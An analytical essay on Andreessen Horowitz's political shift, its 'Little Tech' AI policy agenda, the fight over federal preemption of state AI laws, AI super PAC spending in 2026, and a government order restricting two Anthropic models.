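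Andreessen says the industry moved right because the Democrats broke an unwritten deal in which founders supported the party and its causes and the party treated them as a force for good. Horowitz made much the same complaint in April 2022, when he and Boyle appeared on the ITIF podcast. He objected that senators and the president were attacking Musk for being too rich while Musk's Starlink satellites kept Ukraine connected. He also said that foreign leaders asked him how to copy Silicon Valley, while Washington and the press told people in the Valley that they were bad.

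Critics attribute the shift to financial interests. KQED's *Silicon Valley Elites Move Right, Embrace Trump* (2024) cites experts who say technology executives want less regulation, lower taxes and more government contracts. Jacobin's *Tech Turncoats* (2024) says Andreessen and Horowitz supported Democrats from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton and switched because of Biden's effect on crypto and AI. But Andreessen had already backed a Republican, Mitt Romney, in 2012, according to The New York Review of Books.

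The second and third explanations overlap more than their supporters admit. Both depend on how the Biden administration treated crypto and AI, and they differ mainly over whether investors resented that treatment because they thought it unjust or because it cost them money. The Washington Post gives both explanations in its analysis of donations by the 100 richest Americans, quoted in FlowingData's *Political contributions from billionaires* (2025). The Post says that technology's wealthiest figures rebelled against the administration's "criticism and policing" of their industry and saw Republicans as closer to their libertarian ideals and to their companies' interests.

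The disagreement over regulation was also older than Biden's presidency. Neil Malhotra, a Stanford political economist who surveyed hundreds of technology leaders for a 2017 paper, told The Hill that wealthy entrepreneurs had been "very left-wing" on most issues other than regulation. *How liberals lost tech* (McGillis, 2026) likewise argues that the break did not begin with Biden. If so, founders could have switched parties without changing their opinions, simply by caring more about the one subject on which they had never agreed with Democrats. New rules for crypto and AI would have given them a reason to. This seems the most likely explanation, but it can't be the whole one, because O'Farrell had much the same financial interests as his partners and still chose Harris.

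### Who moved and who did not

The shift hardly reached the industry's employees. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, counted gifts from staff, owners and their immediate families during the 2024 campaign. Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris* reported that donors at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all favored Harris. Alphabet's donors gave her $2.16 million, almost 40 times what they gave Trump, according to the story's figures as reprinted in the Starkville Daily News. The ratio was about 12 to 1 at Microsoft and 9 to 1 at Amazon. At Meta it was 33 to 1, according to figures in ThePrint. About 80 percent of donations from the communications and electronics sector went to Democrats in the last election cycle, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right*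 (2025).

People who donate are more political than their colleagues, so these ratios exaggerate how one-sided the workforce is, and votes are a useful check. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reports that Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, chose Harris by 68 percent to 28. The county swung 8 points toward Trump, but so did California as a whole, so there is no sign of a separate shift among people who live near technology companies. A local Republican leader told Riccardi that the party had gained some members in the county but few from the industry.

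This pattern counts against a purely patriotic explanation. Wider concern for the national interest should have moved engineers to the right as well as investors, and perhaps younger engineers most of all. Resentment of regulators and a wish for lower taxes would mainly move company owners, the group that did shift. Even among owners, the Tech right was a minority in 2024. The New York Review of Books, citing Yahoo, noted that eight of the top 20 contributors to Biden's campaign came from Silicon Valley.

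A minority of owners can still matter a great deal. In July 2024, Musk reportedly planned to give $45 million a month. At that rate, two days of his giving would have exceeded everything Alphabet's employees had given Harris.

### How long the alliance lasted

Social conservatives began turning on the industry within months of Vance's speech. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for a holy war against AI developers, whom he described as traitors and apostates. He then berated Shyam Sankar of Palantir from the audience, telling him that the AI industry has "virtually no ideological overlap" with national conservatism, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA Populists Call for Holy War Against Big Tech*. According to another account of the conference, reposted by TechYes, Sankar was one of very few people there with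 a favorable view of AI.

Boyle may have been more welcome than her industry, because factories and weapons fit a populist program more easily than chatbots do. A month later, Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of military spending, told the Times that her approach was "really appealing to MAGA land".

By the summer of 2026, *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, an essay in The New Atlantis, had declared the partnership dead, giving its dates as 2025 to 2025. The essay treats Boyle's speech as the clearest statement of what the alliance was supposed to be. It finds that technology companies now get their way in the administration while social conservatives get little. Some of its examples, such as wider access to abortion pills, have little to do with Silicon Valley. Its case is stronger on AI, where the White House has repeatedly tried to stop states from imposing even mild limits.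 The essay also calls Boyle's hostility to the state dated, because other technologists had learned to ask for federal support in the name of the national interest. Boyle's own firm had been doing that since 2022.

The alliance between technologists and traditionalists failed. But relations between a16z and the administration held up much better, as Andreessen's appointment to the Pentagon's advisory board in June 2026 indicates. Investors could get contracts and lighter regulation without winning over social conservatives, so they had little reason to make concessions to them.

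Jobs were the hardest issue to settle. At the summit, Vance had said that AI would make workers more productive, just as the cash machine had freed bank tellers for more interesting and better-paid work. The New Atlantis essay describes a meeting at which a prominent Silicon Valley investor promised that AI would lead to a flood of small businesses. When its author asked him in the hallway what kind, he said AI replacements for call centers.

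## Little Tech and AI regulation

Shortly before they endorsed Trump, Boyle's bosses, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), named their firm's political work in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They used "Little Tech" to mean technology startups, as opposed to the large incumbents, and called bad government policy the greatest threat to them. They promised to judge politicians on this subject alone, regardless of party. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, and Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, speak for the agenda on AI. They explained it in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, an a16z podcast from September 2025.

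Boyle did not write the agenda and has said little publicly about AI rules. Her a16z biography does not mention Little Tech, and her known remarks on AI are mostly about defense and competition with China. The firm's positions on licenses and state laws are therefore her colleagues', and she may or may not fully share them.

In 2022, two years before the agenda, Boyle made its central argument about a different market, saying that regulatory capture had kept software out of government. Regulatory capture means that established companies shape the rules to keep rivals out, or, as Andreessen and Horowitz put it, "pull the rope ladder up behind them". McCune's team lobbies for both defense procurement reform and AI policy. But Boyle wants the Pentagon to pick a few big winners, while Perault says the firm wants many companies competing to build the best AI.

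### What one rule costs a startup and a laboratory

The economic argument is about the fixed costs of compliance. McCune compares five people in a garage with a company that has a thousand-person compliance team, and says the same rules can't suit both. Perault adds that many startups in the firm's portfolio have no general counsel and nobody who tracks policy.

His main example is a Colorado law. As he describes it, a company must decide whether its AI has a high-risk use. If so, it must usually assess the likely impact and sometimes audit the technology for bias. A five-person startup that sells software for screening job applicants might spend $1.5 million a year. If lawyers, assessments and audits cost $150,000 of that, compliance would take a tenth of its budget. A laboratory that spends $5 billion a year could do the same for a hundred such products for $15 million, or 0.3 percent of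 its budget. These figures are hypothetical, but compliance would take a larger share of the startup's budget under any plausible figures.

Perault prefers a shorter rule, which Colorado legislators considered at a special session in 2025. It would state that using AI to break the state's anti-discrimination law is illegal, and the attorney general could enforce it. This is what a16z means by regulating the use of AI, not its development. Governments would rely mostly on existing consumer protection, civil rights and criminal law, and would train more officials to enforce it.

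The shorter rule costs a startup less until something goes wrong. A rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision, or why, so the attorney general would need records that no one was required to keep. A law on use also tends to put the blame on whoever applied the model. If the startup built its product on a large laboratory's model, it could face the lawsuit alone, even though the laboratory chose the training data and knows far more about the model's flaws. Small companies may do worse under this principle than the firm suggests.

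Legislators could also exempt small companies. Perault says people often assure him that a bill will cover only three to seven companies, but this doesn't reassure him because a16z wants newcomers at the frontier too, where developers build the most capable models. But a startup that can afford to train such a model can afford lawyers. The objection to rules for frontier developers therefore has to be that they are bad for companies of any size, which needs separate evidence from the burden on a five-person startup.

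### Harms that punishment cannot undo

The best argument for rules on development is that some harms can't be adequately remedied afterward. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, punishing the attacker wouldn't undo the deaths, and an attacker abroad might never face trial. The developer couldn't withdraw an open model, which anyone can download and run. The last good chance to prevent the harm is before release, when the developer can still test the model and hold it back. Governments already require such tests for drugs and aircraft.

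Perault concedes that existing law is "a good place to start" and probably not the end. He cites Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, who wants new policy to address the additional risk that AI creates. But Perault compares preventing harm in advance to predicting that a person will commit a crime and acting against them first. The comparison is poor because testing a product doesn't threaten anyone's liberty the way surveillance does. His better objection is that the tests may burden startups without preventing harm. McCune points to nuclear power, where he says the United States has gained only two or three new plants in 50 years of regulation.

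How much caution is justified depends partly on how close the dangers are. Erik Torenberg, who hosted the conversation, said that AI-assisted bioterrorism and cybertheft seemed "very far away". Nine months later, the government restricted two of Anthropic's models, reportedly in part because of cybersecurity fears.

### Whether a16z speaks for small companies

Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years, which is one reason Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, finds his firm's concern for Little Tech hollow. The firm has also invested in OpenAI, and many large companies share its main legislative goal, a national law that overrides state AI laws. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that companies spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation" and calls their promises fickle.

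Perault replies that the agenda doesn't side with either large or small companies. He says a16z supports anyone who agrees with it, and that it disagreed with large companies when some of them favored licenses for building advanced models. He adds that the firm's funds run for ten years, so it would lose money if people came to think of AI as a scam.

This reply is fair, since a policy can help startups even if Meta also likes it. But a16z's theory predicts that incumbents will want heavy rules because those rules protect them. That fits 2023, when large companies asked for licensing. In the following years, though, many of the same companies joined a16z in asking Congress to override state laws, which the theory explains poorly. The simplest explanation is that rules on development cost large companies money too.

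### Boyle on the race with China

Boyle moderated a panel on China in March 2024, but she gave her own view more clearly in an interview with Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, at her firm's 2026 summit. In The a16z Show's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026), she said Washington understands AI to be "zero sum", meaning one country's gain is another's loss, while Silicon Valley likes to think everyone can gain. She also said America's adversaries were watching "contracting wars that are playing out in press releases". She probably meant Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after that dispute.

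Karp answered that AI companies already treat their rivalry with one another as zero-sum, and said he expected one or perhaps two providers of large models to survive. He warned that if Silicon Valley takes away white-collar jobs and lets down the military, the public will want to nationalize its technology. He advised the companies to agree on rules among themselves, as Hollywood did with film ratings, before Washington writes worse ones.

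When Boyle interviewed Karp, she did not challenge his forecast of one or two providers, which leaves very little room for Little Tech at the frontier. McCune says a similar forecast alarmed a16z under Biden, when powerful officials told the firm's founders that only two or three companies would be able to compete in AI and that the government should keep those companies under tight control.

Boyle's zero-sum view is also hard to reconcile with the agenda's support for open models. If China's gain is America's loss, it seems reckless to publish powerful models that the Chinese army can download. McCune answers that nobody could have locked the technology down, since China has capable models of its own, and that America gains influence when other countries use American products. This argument works while American open models are about as good as Chinese ones, but it weakens if the American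 models pull well ahead, as they would if America won the race.

At the same summit, Boyle discussed AI and free speech with Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy (Rogers and Boyle, 2026, *Sarah Rogers*). According to the firm's summary, the risks they covered included censorship and overregulation, and Rogers wants "AI with a Western soul". The summary does not give Boyle's opinion.

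### The fight over state laws

Perault bases the case for federal preemption on the Constitution. Congress governs interstate commerce, so he thinks it should regulate how companies build models, and states should punish harmful conduct within their borders. He also thinks some state AI laws may be unconstitutional, because a state may not place burdens on out-of-state businesses that far outweigh the benefits to its own residents. A developer in Washington State, for example, would have to pay to comply with laws in California and New York.

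In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget package, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. McCune says people wrongly believed it would block every state AI law. He also blames a disorganized industry and the choice of a party-line bill, which one or two Republican senators could block. The margin suggests that more than one or two Republicans had doubts, although senators often abandon a provision once they can see it will fail.

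The administration was friendlier. According to Fortune (2025), it unveiled its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, at an event that the hosts of the *All-In* podcast, mostly venture capitalists, helped run. Perault praised the plan's division of work between Washington and the states and its programs for retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI. McCune thought the change of tone mattered most. He said policy under Biden had been about safety "with a splash of innovation", whereas the plan put winning first. But the plan could not override state laws, so a16z still needed Congress to do that.

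Congress has since asked for more in return for preempting state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years instead of ten. A safety group still complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to pair preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), citing Reuters. Under that draft, a16z would get its national standard only by accepting the federal control over development that it opposes. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to pass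 anything on AI before the midterms except perhaps a weak measure on electricity costs.

### What the election money bought

McCune concluded from the moratorium's defeat that the industry needed a political organization, and he announced that a16z was donating to one, Leading the Future. It is a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a single national rulebook. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to filings cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

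Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The a16z side beat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. McCune had complained that effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement funds work on AI risk, had outspent the industry for a decade. The safety side did outspend its opponents in this race, though much of its support came from another AI company.

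After New York, the two networks mostly avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Backing likely winners makes a group look powerful. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC also funded by a16z, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in the midterms. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calculates that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

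Leading the Future also lost its largest bet on a competitive general election, spending $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that the network ended the cycle with just over $20 million. Such groups can still influence legislators who fear becoming the next target, but White argues that Fairshake's losses have weakened that fear, and Leading the Future's losses probably have too. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

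### A Republican administration restricts AI models

In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz said they had discussed AI with Trump over dinner. Masnick quotes Horowitz's account, in which Trump called AI very scary but said America had to win. Horowitz agreed that the government should wait for real problems. He compared regulating AI in advance to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that goes 500 miles an hour.

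In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for all customers to comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists the reported causes as a warning from Amazon's chief executive, concerns about Chinese access and cybersecurity fears. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

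Masnick adds that the administration made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 and was furious with Meta for refusing to let officials vet its models. He calls all this a worse version of what Andreessen and Horowitz had accused Biden of planning. Because neither man objected, he concludes that they wanted access and power all along. He quotes Horowitz's 2024 complaint that Biden would not meet them.

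A few weeks of silence is weak evidence of anyone's motives. The order to Anthropic also concerned foreign access, and a firm that often talks about beating China might sincerely support it. But the order is hard to reconcile with regulating use rather than development, because it cut people off from two finished models by nationality, regardless of how they used them.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Startups may need such a process more than Anthropic does, because a large laboratory can survive suddenly losing its best product, while a startup with only one product might not.
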